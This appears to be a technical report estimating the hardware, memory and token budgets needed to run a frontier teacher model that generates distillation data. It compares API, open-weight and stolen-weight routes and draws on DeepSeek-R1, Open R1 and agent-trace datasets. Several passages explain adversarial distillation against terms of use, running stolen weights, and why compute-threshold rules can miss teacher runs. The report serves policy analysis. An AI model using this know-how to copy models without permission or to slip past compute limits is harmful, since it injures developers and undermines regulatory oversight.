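# The hardware needed to run a frontier teacher model for distillation data

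## What a teacher model does, and three ways to get one

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and the aim is to keep much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of its running cost. Leading laboratories regularly distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Outsiders also distil models, sometimes against the developer's wishes, and the post accuses three Chinese companies of doing so with Anthropic's Claude models.

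The meaning of "distillation" has changed since Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean introduced the technique in 2015. Their student learned from "soft labels", the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer, as *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) recounts. Soft labels carry more information than a bare answer, but using them requires access to those probabilities. Today most people use the word to mean training a weaker model to predict text that a stronger model wrote. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the newsletter Interconnects, suggests "synthetic data" as a better name. It also points out that the 2015 technique does not work on models sold through an online service, because the seller does not expose the information it needs. Training on the written outputs of those models does work.

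### From prompts to a trained student

The student's developer first collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, often with known answers. The teacher writes one or more responses to each prompt, and a filter removes the bad ones. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the remaining responses. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

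*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) sets this out formally. For each problem q, the procedure draws several samples y from the teacher, each consisting of a line of reasoning and an answer. After processing, the student trains to minimise

loss = − Σ log P(yₜ | q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. P is the probability that the student gives to that token after the prompt and all earlier tokens, so a lower loss means that the student is more likely to write what the teacher wrote. The formula uses only the teacher's text, so the distiller needs only a collection of the teacher's responses. The text of one response, including the step-by-step reasoning where that is visible, is called a trace.

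*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in unusual detail how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built its reasoning model of that name and then six smaller models. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. It checked many answers with fixed rules. For others, it had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge the response against a reference answer, so filtering also took some computing time. It also discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks, then fine-tuned six existing open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the combined set. The reasoning traces came from an intermediate version of R1, so a teacher does not have to be a finished product.

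The teacher has to write even the traces that the filter later removes, so the hardware needed depends on the yield, which is the share of traces that survive. At a yield of one half, the teacher writes two tokens for every one that the student trains on. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a small example, asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to explain how to reach the answer to each of 2,674 training examples. The first round produced 1,915 usable explanations and a second produced another 493, which together covered 90.1% of the examples. This was a fairly easy case, because the prompt already contained the correct answer and an explanation counted as usable if any reasoning text came back. A real check on hard problems would probably remove more.

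### Why the teacher only has to run

Inference means running a finished model to get outputs from it. It takes far less hardware than training, which changes the model's parameters, the billions of learned numbers that fix its behaviour. In training, the machines run each example forward through the model, work backwards to find how every parameter should change, store the intermediate results, and keep all the chips synchronised, for weeks or months if the model is large. Inference needs only the forward run and leaves the parameters unchanged. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether governments could still restrain AI development, puts the need at 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model and "only a few" to run it. Serving millions of users takes far more than a few chips, but a distiller doesn't need that capacity because it is a single user.

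The prompts are also independent of one another, so a distiller can spread them over several machines or run them on one machine for longer. The distiller needs only enough linked chips to hold one copy of the model.

DeepSeek reported using 147,000 chip-hours to make R1 from an existing base model, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 of those hours, or about 3%. That share would be even smaller if the total included training the base model.

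Some newer methods require the teacher to stay loaded while the student trains. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) covers on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text the student has written, and self-distillation, in which a model with a hint in its prompt teaches the same model without the hint. With written traces, the teacher finishes before the student's training begins, so its hardware needs can be calculated separately.

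### Holding the model and writing quickly

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the machine processes the prompt's tokens together, since they are all available from the start. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Every decode step fetches parameters from memory again, so the speed at which a chip can move data usually limits decode more than the speed at which it can calculate. Operators reduce the problem by running many requests together, so that one fetch serves all of them.

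Generating reasoning traces is decode-heavy. A contest problem is a few lines long, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics contests, and more than 18,000 on the hardest problems.

The number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, which take up 671 gigabytes (GB) at one byte each. Quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, reduces the memory needed but can reduce quality. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most parameters sit in separate blocks called experts and a small routing component picks a few experts for each token. The amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, which number about 37 billion, or one eighteenth of the total. All 671 billion must still be quickly accessible because the next token may use different experts.

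The relevant chips are Nvidia's data-centre processors, usually installed eight to a server, or node. The H100 is the usual basis for comparison. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) rates it at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and lists 1,280 GB of memory for sixteen H100s, or 80 GB each. The H200 calculates at about the same speed but has more and faster memory. The B200, from the next generation, improves on both calculation speed and memory.

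Hardware for running a model has to be judged on both memory and throughput. A machine can hold the model only if it meets the memory floor, the least chip memory that fits the weights (the stored parameters) and the working data of at least one request. A node of eight H100s has 640 GB, so it cannot hold R1 at one byte per parameter. Throughput, measured in tokens per second per chip with many requests running together, determines how long a job takes and what it costs.

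Hardware either has enough memory to run the teacher or it doesn't, but lower throughput only means that generating the data takes longer. A distiller with one node that holds the model might wait a month for the traces, or rent ten such nodes and wait three days. A hobbyist who gets one answer from a very large model has not shown that the same machine could generate 300,000 answers, and the size of a commercial provider's fleet is a poor guide to the hardware needed for one dataset.

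### Three routes to a teacher

How much of this hardware the distiller has to find depends on who holds the weights and who owns the chips.

A commercial API is a paid connection through which a customer's software sends prompts and receives text. The developer keeps the weights and runs the model on its own chips or its cloud supplier's. The researchers who used GPT-5-mini took this route. Interconnects describes it as a shortcut to more compute, because a large cluster is a heavy financial commitment and an API charges by use. But the customer gets only what the provider chooses to send back. Companies typically hide a reasoning model's full working from users, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

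When a teacher has open weights, anyone may download its parameters, but the distiller must supply the chips to run it. For example, *Compress-Distill* (2026) uses two open teachers and four students of 0.8 to 20 billion parameters. The name of one teacher, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, gives the two numbers that matter, its 397 billion total parameters and the 17 billion that are active.

Stolen weights are a closed model's files, which someone has copied without permission and runs. Commentators sometimes call API distillation theft too, but Sokhansanj (2026) objects in the legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that a distiller who sends prompts never breaks into the developer's systems to download anything, and that the model remains a black box to them. A thief who has the weights can examine the model's internals. Running stolen weights takes the same machine as running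 open weights for a model of the same size, but the law treats the two differently, and people may be looking for the stolen copy.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who owns the chips | What the distiller pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial API | The developer | The developer or its cloud supplier | Tokens |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads them | The distiller or a rental company | Chips, bought or by the hour |
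| Stolen weights | The developer and the thief | The thief or a rental company | Chips, bought or by the hour |

When counting hardware, renting a node can be treated like owning one, because the renter chooses the machine, loads the model and pays for the idle hours. Unlike private ownership, though, renting involves another company that could notice the activity.

Permission is a separate matter. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under an open model's permissive licence. It describes adversarial distillation as typically involving outsiders who have access only to a model's outputs and train on them, often in breach of the terms of use. A developer that distils its own model holds the weights and controls the chips, so its hardware calculation is similar to that for the open-weight route.

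### An open model on someone else's chips

Many companies run published weights on their own chips and sell access by the token. The weights are public, but as with a commercial API, the seller owns the chips and returns only text. The distiller needs no chips of its own, so this case should count as a commercial API when estimating hardware.

Using a hosted open-weight model is otherwise similar to running one yourself. The host sees the traffic, but the model's developer does not, and if the host turns a customer away, the weights are still public. The traces are also likely to be fuller than a closed model's, because open reasoning models show their reasoning. Safeguards depend on the host. *DeepSeek-R1* advises companies that build services on open models to add risk controls comparable to DeepSeek's own, because a locally run copy doesn't include them. The host may also serve a quantized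 copy to save memory, in which case the traces come from a slightly altered version of the teacher.

Some hosts reserve machines for one customer and charge by the hour. This arrangement belongs with the open-weight route because the customer again bears the cost of slow throughput. Whether a host bills by token or by chip-hour is a fair test of which route an arrangement belongs to.

### Why limits on compute can miss the teacher

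Many proposals to restrain AI count the operations used in training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training runs above a stated total, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A distiller, however, uses a teacher that someone else has already trained. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running it takes roughly two operations per active parameter per token, so a reference job of 300,000 traces, at 10,000 output tokens each, needs about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some eighteen thousand times less. The job might not count towards a training limit at all, since their draft agreement defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and writing traces does not do that. The student's fine-tuning would count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds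 Against Legal Loopholes*, warn that distillation could keep a model under a legal threshold it would otherwise have crossed, and they advise regulators to allow for a reduction in training compute of up to about tenfold. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would go further and add the larger model's training compute to the student's. Limits on cluster size have a similar weakness, because a teacher needs so few chips, although the draft by Scher and colleagues caps unmonitored clusters by memory as well as speed and so bears on both hardware questions. Some teacher runs are large, though. Interconnects reports that the makers of Olmo 3, an open model, used millions of chip-hours to generate synthetic data.

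## How many tokens a distillation dataset takes

Three quantities determine how much text the teacher has to write:

tokens to generate = traces kept × average length ÷ yield

A distiller who wants 100,000 usable traces of 8,000 tokens each and expects to discard half of the teacher's output needs the teacher to generate 100,000 × 8,000 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 billion tokens. This assumes that discarded traces are about as long as kept ones. They may well be longer, because a model that cannot solve a problem can keep writing until it reaches the length limit, and the true total would then be higher. The formula also leaves out prompt tokens, which add little for a maths problem but a great deal for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

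### DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens

DeepSeek has published a breakdown by subject of the dataset behind its six distilled models. The last column below multiplies the two before it.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 2.41 billion |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 1.57 billion |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 4,929 | 0.05 billion |
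| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 0.03 billion |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 0.25 billion |
| All | 804,745 | 5,355 | 4.31 billion |

Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the examples and 92% of the tokens. General examples make up 22% of the dataset but only 6% of its tokens. Science and engineering make up a very small share, about 10,000 examples.

The 4.3 billion tokens include only output that passed the filter, and DeepSeek doesn't report what fraction passed for this dataset. If half passed, the teacher would have written about 8 billion tokens for the four reasoning subjects. The general examples required less new text because DeepSeek reused some from an earlier model's training data.

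### How much the filter removes

DeepSeek did not release its traces, so others tried to recreate them. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) describes one attempt by the company, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote 800,000 answers to 400,000 maths problems, usually two per problem, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer. About 75% of the problems needed fewer than 8,000 tokens, and most of the others needed the full 16,000. These figures suggest a total of between 3 and 8 billion tokens, compared with the 12.8 billion that the limit allowed.

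An automatic checker found at least one correct answer for 55% of the problems. Some problems failed because their reference answers were missing or in a form the checker couldn't read, so Hugging Face had a second model judge a portion of the rejected problems and recovered 28,000 of them. The published dataset covers 220,000 problems.

A distiller who keeps one trace for each of those problems uses 220,000 of the 800,000 traces, or 27.5%. Keeping every correct trace could raise the yield to about 55%, if both answers to each solved problem were right. Hugging Face found that a subset of 94,000 problems trained a better student than the remaining 131,000, which probably contained easier questions. Using one trace for each of the 94,000 would keep 12% of R1's output. Filtering for correct answers may therefore remove less than choosing which problems to train on.

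Yields can also be much higher. Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason*, gave two teachers 300,000 maths questions and kept 242,000 (81%), even though both teachers had to answer correctly. The questions came from an NVIDIA dataset that already included answers from R1, so someone may have already removed the worst problems.

### Long and short teachers

The two teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. R1 generated about 15,500 tokens per answer and gpt-oss-120b about 3,500. Across 300,000 questions, that is roughly 4.7 billion tokens for R1 and 1.1 billion for gpt-oss-120b.

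Shmidman and colleagues then trained two 12-billion-parameter students on each set of traces. Mistral-Nemo predates reasoning models, while Nemotron-Nano's earlier training had already included R1 traces. The scores are percentages of problems solved with eight attempts at each.

| Student | Test | Score, gpt-oss traces | Score, R1 traces | Student's tokens per answer, gpt-oss traces | Student's tokens per answer, R1 traces |
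|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12,951 | 29,328 |
| Mistral-Nemo | GSM8K | 96.4 | 97.2 | 609 | 3,883 |
| Mistral-Nemo | MATH-500 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 3,456 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron-Nano | AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 7,980 | 20,179 |
| Nemotron-Nano | GSM8K | 97.0 | 97.7 | 375 | 2,010 |
| Nemotron-Nano | MATH-500 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 1,350 | 5,931 |

The scores are close throughout. The largest gap is on AIME 2025, a contest for American high-school students, but it amounts to only two of the test's 30 problems. Student models trained on the shorter traces also wrote shorter answers, which makes them cheaper to run.

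Giving each student eight attempts at a problem can hide differences in how reliably students solve it on the first. Every student trained on about 11.5 billion tokens, so those with the short traces went through their dataset about fourteen times and those with the long traces about three times. The short traces therefore took less teacher time but the same student time. The experiment covers only mathematics, and Shmidman and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to programming or writing.

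A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used five teachers to produce training data for agents from the same mix of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, had the highest benchmark scores of the five but produced the weakest student, which averaged 11.9% across three tests. The students of the four open-weight teachers averaged between 16% and 19%. The paper ranked a quantized copy of GLM-4.7, an older model, as the best teacher after adjusting for how widely scores varied on each test. Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, writes in the post *How distillation is used today* that the best teacher is often a smaller model that nobody expected. He adds that written outputs are very hard to train on without the teacher's reasoning, which closed models usually hide. That could explain the weak result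 for GPT-5.3-Codex, although a difference in style could too.

### From a thousand traces to a million

In early 2025 several groups argued that very small datasets were enough. The s1K dataset had 1,000 maths questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini Flash, and LIMO had 817 examples. According to Hugging Face, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on s1K beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. Part of the gain came from a technique that forces the student to reason for longer. At 10,000 tokens per trace, 1,000 examples take about 10 million tokens.

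The usual explanation is that the student had already learned the mathematics in its original training, and the examples only taught it to reason at length before answering. If so, a small dataset works only where the student already has the knowledge. The comparison with o1-preview is also dated, because newer systems have long overtaken that early reasoning model.

Other groups built larger datasets. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) worked on recipes for large reasoning datasets, and an early release from the project had 114,000 traces. In Hugging Face's February 2025 tests, the project's 7-billion-parameter student solved 30.0% of AIME 2024. A student trained on Hugging Face's own 94,000 problems reached 36.7%, and DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size reached 43.3%.

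A few months later, Hugging Face's *OpenR1-Distill-7B* used a larger set of 350,000 verified R1 traces in mathematics, code and science. The student scored 52.7% on AIME 2024 against 51.3% for DeepSeek's model. It was slightly ahead on science and programming tests but behind on MATH-500, at 89.0% against 93.5%. DeepSeek's model had not changed between the two comparisons, yet its AIME score moved by eight points. Differences of this size may reflect how many answers the testers sampled, so the scores support the general claim that more traces helped but not a precise estimate of how much.

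More recent work suggests that adding examples to a dataset does little good unless the prompts also become more varied. Raoof and colleagues expanded their agent dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 examples by having the teacher attempt the same tasks more often. Scores on two tests changed by +3 and −2 points, both within the margin of error. When they instead rewrote some of the tasks to add variety, the same expansion raised the scores by 7.7 and 5.0 points. Lambert estimates that recent fine-tuning datasets contain around one million prompts and says that finding the prompts is often the hardest part. One million traces of 10,000 tokens each would total 10 billion tokens before filtering.

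The largest synthetic datasets go beyond question answering. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite existing Python code in two passes, which produced 18.8 billion tokens, and another to rewrite mathematical web pages, which produced 3.88 billion. If each pass over the code rewrote every file, the model wrote about 38 billion tokens in total. Rewriting differs from solving problems because the length of the output depends on the source text and there is no final answer to check.

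Training totals often count the same text several times. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, fine-tuned NVIDIA models on budgets of 33 billion and 100 billion tokens. Such budgets count the tokens the student processes, which can include prompts and repeated passes over the data. Shmidman and colleagues' students processed 11.5 billion tokens from as little as 0.85 billion tokens of traces.

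### A reference job for comparing hardware

This report compares the three routes to a teacher using a reference job of 300,000 traces of 10,000 tokens each, or 3 billion output tokens. The number of traces matches the comparison by Shmidman and colleagues, and 10,000 tokens is close to the midpoint between the trace lengths of their two teachers. The low and high variants use the two measured lengths.

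| Variant | Traces generated | Output tokens per trace | Total output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300,000 | 3,500 | About 1 billion |
| Reference | 300,000 | 10,000 | 3 billion |
| High | 300,000 | 15,500 | About 5 billion |

All three count the traces that the teacher writes, before filtering. The reference job leaves about 243,000 usable traces at a yield of 81%, or about 82,000 at Open R1's 27.5%. DeepSeek's dataset is towards the high end in tokens, despite its shorter average trace, because it had more than twice as many examples. A million-prompt dataset like the one Lambert describes would be about three reference jobs.

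### Agents read far more than they write

In the reference job, the teacher reads a short question and writes a long answer. Much of the newer training data comes from agents, which work on a task over many turns. In each turn, the model calls a tool, such as a terminal or a file editor, and reads the result. The record of a whole task is called a session.

*Open-SWE-Traces* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) contains 207,489 sessions in which two open-weight teachers tried to fix real software problems. Sessions averaged between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the teacher and the software that connected it to its tools. Turns were 234 to 313 tokens long, so a session came to between 18,000 and 31,000 output tokens, about two to three times the length of a trace in the reference job.

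The paper also reports 6.8 billion tokens of teacher output in total. At its average number of turns per session, that is about 287,000 sessions, considerably more than it published. The difference may be due to filtering, which removed unfinished sessions, sessions with empty patches or malformed tool calls, and sessions in which the agent had looked for the solution in the project's version history. Of the published sessions, 65,244 (31%) solved their problem, although the paper gives a pass rate of 40.6%. A distiller who kept only solved sessions would need about three sessions for each one used.

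After distillation, the student, a model with 30 billion total parameters, improved from 51.6% to 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and from 33.5% to 57.1% on a version covering several programming languages.

#### Why the reading adds up

An agent sends the model the whole session history at every turn. If each turn adds 1,200 tokens, counting both the model's text and the tool's reply, the history is 72,000 tokens long after 60 turns. By then the model has taken in about 2.1 million tokens, because it has read the first turn's text 59 times, the second's 58 times, and so on. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this growth exponential, but with a fixed number of tokens added per turn it is quadratic, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the tokens read.

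Caching avoids most of the repeated work. The machine stores its results from processing earlier text and reuses them in the next turn, so it only has to process the new text. In the coding sessions in *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), cached text made up 94.1% of all input tokens. Bai and colleagues found that reading from the cache was still the largest cost in every phase of the work for one Claude model, even though a cached token costs far less than an output token. A distiller who owns the machine avoids these charges but needs memory to hold the cache.

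*Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026) reports that one agent averaged 2.60 million tokens read from the cache, 48,700 new input tokens and about 37,800 output tokens per task. At those rates, the 3 billion output tokens of the reference job would cover about 79,000 tasks. The teacher would also have to process 3.9 billion new input tokens and read about 206 billion tokens from the cache. For an agentic dataset, then, counting only output tokens leaves out most of the work.

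Token use in a single session is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found that total tokens on the same task could differ by a factor of up to 30 between runs, and the runs that used the most tokens were not more accurate. Agents in those runs kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Across 100,000 sessions the variation should largely average out, but a distiller would need a trial batch to estimate the average.

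#### Stored text and the teacher's share of it

Token counts for agent datasets usually include the text of each session once, along with tool output that the teacher did not write. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 36,000 tokens per session. The dataset from Singhal and colleagues has 39.4 billion tokens in more than one million sessions, a similar average of less than 39,400 per session.

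The teacher can write a small share of a dataset's tokens. In the agent dataset in *SoFT* (2026), it wrote 7.3 million of 53.6 million tokens, or 14%. The same share of Singhal and colleagues' 39.4 billion tokens would be about 5 billion. Their teachers probably wrote more than that, because the *SoFT* dataset leaves out the teacher's reasoning.

Singhal and colleagues also used traces that a stricter filter would reject. They reserved the best traces for fine-tuning and put the others, including some from older teachers, into an earlier training stage. These made up about 10% of the text in that stage, but removing them lowered the student's later scores by 2.5 to 6.6 points on three tests. Developers who train in several stages can therefore get more useful data from a teacher run than the fine-tuning yield suggests.

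#### Somewhere for the agent to work

An agent also needs an environment, usually an isolated copy of a software project in which it can run commands and tests. The sessions in *SWE-Master* (2026) ran in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it depends on. Raoof and colleagues used rented sandboxes, and Ahmad and colleagues used a public collection of more than 32,000 packaged tasks. The containers mainly need ordinary processors rather than AI chips, but building them takes work. While a test runs, the teacher has to wait or serve another session.

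In *SWE-Master*, most solved problems took between 20 and 60 turns, and the success rate fell as the number of turns rose. A distiller who wants long, successful sessions should therefore expect a low yield. Very short sessions were poor training material. Of the three filters that Raoof and colleagues tried on finished sessions, the best removed sessions with fewer than five turns, and its advantage remained when they held the number of training tokens equal.

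### Traces that are already public

Some distillers don't need to run a teacher because others have already published datasets of teacher outputs. The table lists some of the larger ones. Several may overlap because their makers drew on the same collections of problems.

| Published by | Size | Teacher | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Mixture-of-Thoughts | 350,000 traces | DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics, code, science |
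| Hugging Face, OpenR1-Math | 220,000 problems | DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics |
| Shmidman and colleagues | 242,000 problems, two traces each | DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b | Mathematics |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 207,489 sessions | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B | Software engineering |
| Raoof and colleagues | 100,000 sessions | GLM-4.7, quantized | Software repair, terminal use |

Hugging Face has also released the 800,000 unfiltered answers from Open R1, which come close to or exceed the high variant of the reference job. Anyone can download these files and would need AI chips only to train the student. A rule restricting teacher runs would not affect data that is already public. The 7-billion-parameter student that matched DeepSeek's own on AIME 2024 was trained on Mixture-of-Thoughts, so public traces are good enough to reproduce a respectable early-2025 model.

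These datasets mostly cover mathematics, followed by programming, and the programming data leans towards a few languages. The sessions from Ahmad and colleagues include 48,179 in Python but only 683 in C and 302 in C++. The datasets are also limited by their teachers. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so its traces can pass on little of what newer models have learned.

Raoof and colleagues show how well a student performs outside the subjects it trained on. Their 32-billion-parameter student solved 54.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but only 23.6% in GAIA, a test of general research and assistant tasks. It scored 47.8% on a test of medical record work, while a rival trained on 264,000 open examples scored 62.6%.

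The gap is widest in new subjects. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which he considers American laboratories far ahead. A distiller moving into such a field would have to collect new prompts and have a strong model answer them. Lambert thinks distillation is probably most useful in this situation. He also thinks its overall contribution is shrinking, because developers now get more of a model's final performance from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training.

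## Open-weight teachers and the memory they need

The memory needed to run an open-weight teacher follows from a short formula:

memory = N × b + R × L × k

N is the total number of parameters and b is the number of bytes per parameter, so N × b is the size of the weights. R is the number of requests running at once, L is the number of tokens in each request (the prompt plus the answer so far), and k is the number of bytes of cache per token. Setting R to 1 gives the minimum memory. The formula leaves out the working space that the software also needs.

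The cache holds results for every earlier token in each of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. So k depends on the number of layers and how much the model stores in each. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers and a compact design that stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. That is about 35,000 numbers per token, so at two bytes each, k is about 70 kilobytes. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 78 layers and stores the same 576 numbers in each, according to the configuration in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*. Its k is therefore about 90 kilobytes.

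### DeepSeek-R1 as a worked case

At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, R1's weights take up 671 GB. A single trace of 10,000 tokens adds 0.7 GB of cache. With some overhead in the stored files, the model needs at least about 700 GB of memory. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB and can hold it, but eight H100s have 640 GB, so a distiller with H100s needs two nodes. At 4 bits the weights shrink to about 340 GB, and four H200s (564 GB) or eight H100s are enough.

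SGLang's developers, who make a program for running large models, recommend the same machines. They also list a 16-bit version of R1 that needs two nodes of H200s or four nodes of H100s. A distiller has little reason to use it, because DeepSeek published R1 at 8 bits and converting the weights to 16 bits makes them larger without adding information.

After loading the 8-bit weights, the H200 node has about 450 GB free, enough for about 600 traces of 10,000 tokens even if all reached full length at once. An agent session with a history of 72,000 tokens takes up 5 GB of cache, so the same node could hold only about 90 of them. A node of eight AMD MI300X chips has 1,536 GB in total and could hold nearly twice as many traces or sessions.

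People who have run R1 have needed more memory than these figures suggest. Hugging Face told a reader that R1 fits on two nodes of H100s, but that the Open R1 team had used four to keep the cache from filling up. By the formula, two nodes should have had room for about 500 traces at the project's limit of 16,000 tokens each.

A similar discrepancy appears in dstack's *DeepSeek R1 inference performance*, which compares programs for running R1 on a single node. With 128 simultaneous requests on eight H200s, vLLM slowed down sharply when answers reached 6,400 tokens. dstack attributed this to memory pressure, but those requests, with prompts of 3,200 tokens, should have needed only about 86 GB of cache. SGLang stayed steady on the same machine, so the more likely cause is that vLLM had not yet been adapted to R1's compact cache. The formula gives a minimum, and a distiller would have to test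 how close a particular program comes to it.

### Why idle experts still need memory

A model like R1 has to stay in memory whole because each token may need different experts. In GLM-5.2, for example, 75 of the 78 layers contain 256 experts each, and a router picks eight of a layer's experts for every token. If the router picked at random, one token would use about 3% of a layer's experts and 100 tokens would use about 96%.

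Batching many requests has the same effect within a single step, because 100 requests each generating one token together use nearly every expert. Real routing isn't random, and a run that covered only mathematics would probably use some experts more than others, but the distiller can't know in advance which ones a prompt will need.

Experts also hold about 725 billion of GLM-5.2's 753 billion parameters, calculated from the dimensions that SemiAnalysis lists. A machine that kept only the other 28 billion in fast memory would have to fetch experts from slower memory or storage for every token.

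### Quantization and long reasoning

Quantizing R1 from 8 bits to 4 lets a distiller run it on one node of H100s instead of two. The loss in quality depends partly on who did the quantization.

Some developers now train their models at low precision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, published with the company's largest model, reports that training used 4-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onwards. DeepSeek's V4 Pro stores its experts at 4 bits and most of its other parameters at 8, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The benchmark scores of these models already reflect any loss in quality from low precision. GLM-5.2, in contrast, is released at 16 bits. Compressing it to 4 bits changes the model slightly, so Z.ai's scores may not hold for the compressed version.

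Compression seems most likely to do damage in long reasoning, because the teacher builds each token on the ones before it and a single error can send the rest of a trace in the wrong direction. If compression caused one such error in every million tokens, a trace of 10,000 tokens would go wrong 1% of the time. At one error in every 100,000 tokens, the figure would be nearly 10%.

Even the worse case might be acceptable. If a distiller's yield is 55% and compression spoils a tenth of the good traces, the yield falls to about 50% and the teacher has to write about 11% more tokens for the same number of good traces. That is a small increase in exchange for halving the memory. Compression is less attractive when there is no answer to check, because the damaged traces stay in the dataset and the student learns from them. Even when there is an answer, checking it misses traces that reach the right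 result by bad reasoning.

A quantized copy of GLM-4.7 was the best teacher for agents in the tests by Raoof and colleagues, so a compressed model can teach well over long sessions, although the uncompressed model might have done better. A distiller can measure the difference for any teacher by giving the same 1,000 prompts to the quantized and original versions and comparing the yields. This would take about 20 million tokens, less than 1% of the reference job, and would reliably show a difference of five points or more.

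### Open models at the end of 2026

Multiplying parameters by bytes underestimates the size of a compressed model, because the formats store scaling factors alongside the weights and developers usually leave some sensitive parts at higher precision. By that calculation, Amazon's Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model released in December 2026, should take up 550 GB at 4 bits and 1,100 GB at 8. The downloads are 626 GB and 1,170 GB, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. The gap is wider for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. Its 4-bit version should take up 275 GB but is about 330 gibibytes, or 354 GB, according to Raschka's *Nemotron 3 Ultra Latent MoE*.

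The table uses the published sizes for those two models where they exist. For the others, it adds 15% to the simple estimate at 4 bits and 6% at 8 bits, in line with Ergo. The number of H200s is the smallest of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 that leaves at least 10% of the memory free for the cache and working space.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size at 4 bits | H200s at 4 bits | Size at 8 bits | H200s at 8 bits |
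|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 117 billion | 5 billion | 67 GB | 1 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 160 GB | 2 | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 550 billion | 55 billion | 354 GB | 4 | 580 GB | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 390 GB | 4 | 710 GB | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 430 GB | 4 | 800 GB | 8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 590 GB | 8 | 1,080 GB | 16 |
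| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | – | 580 GB | 8 | 1,060 GB | 16 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | 626 GB | 8 | 1,170 GB | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.65 trillion | 49 billion | 950 GB | 8 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,600 GB | 16 | – | – |

Dashes in the 8-bit columns mark models that their developers already publish mostly at 4 bits, so a larger version would add nothing.

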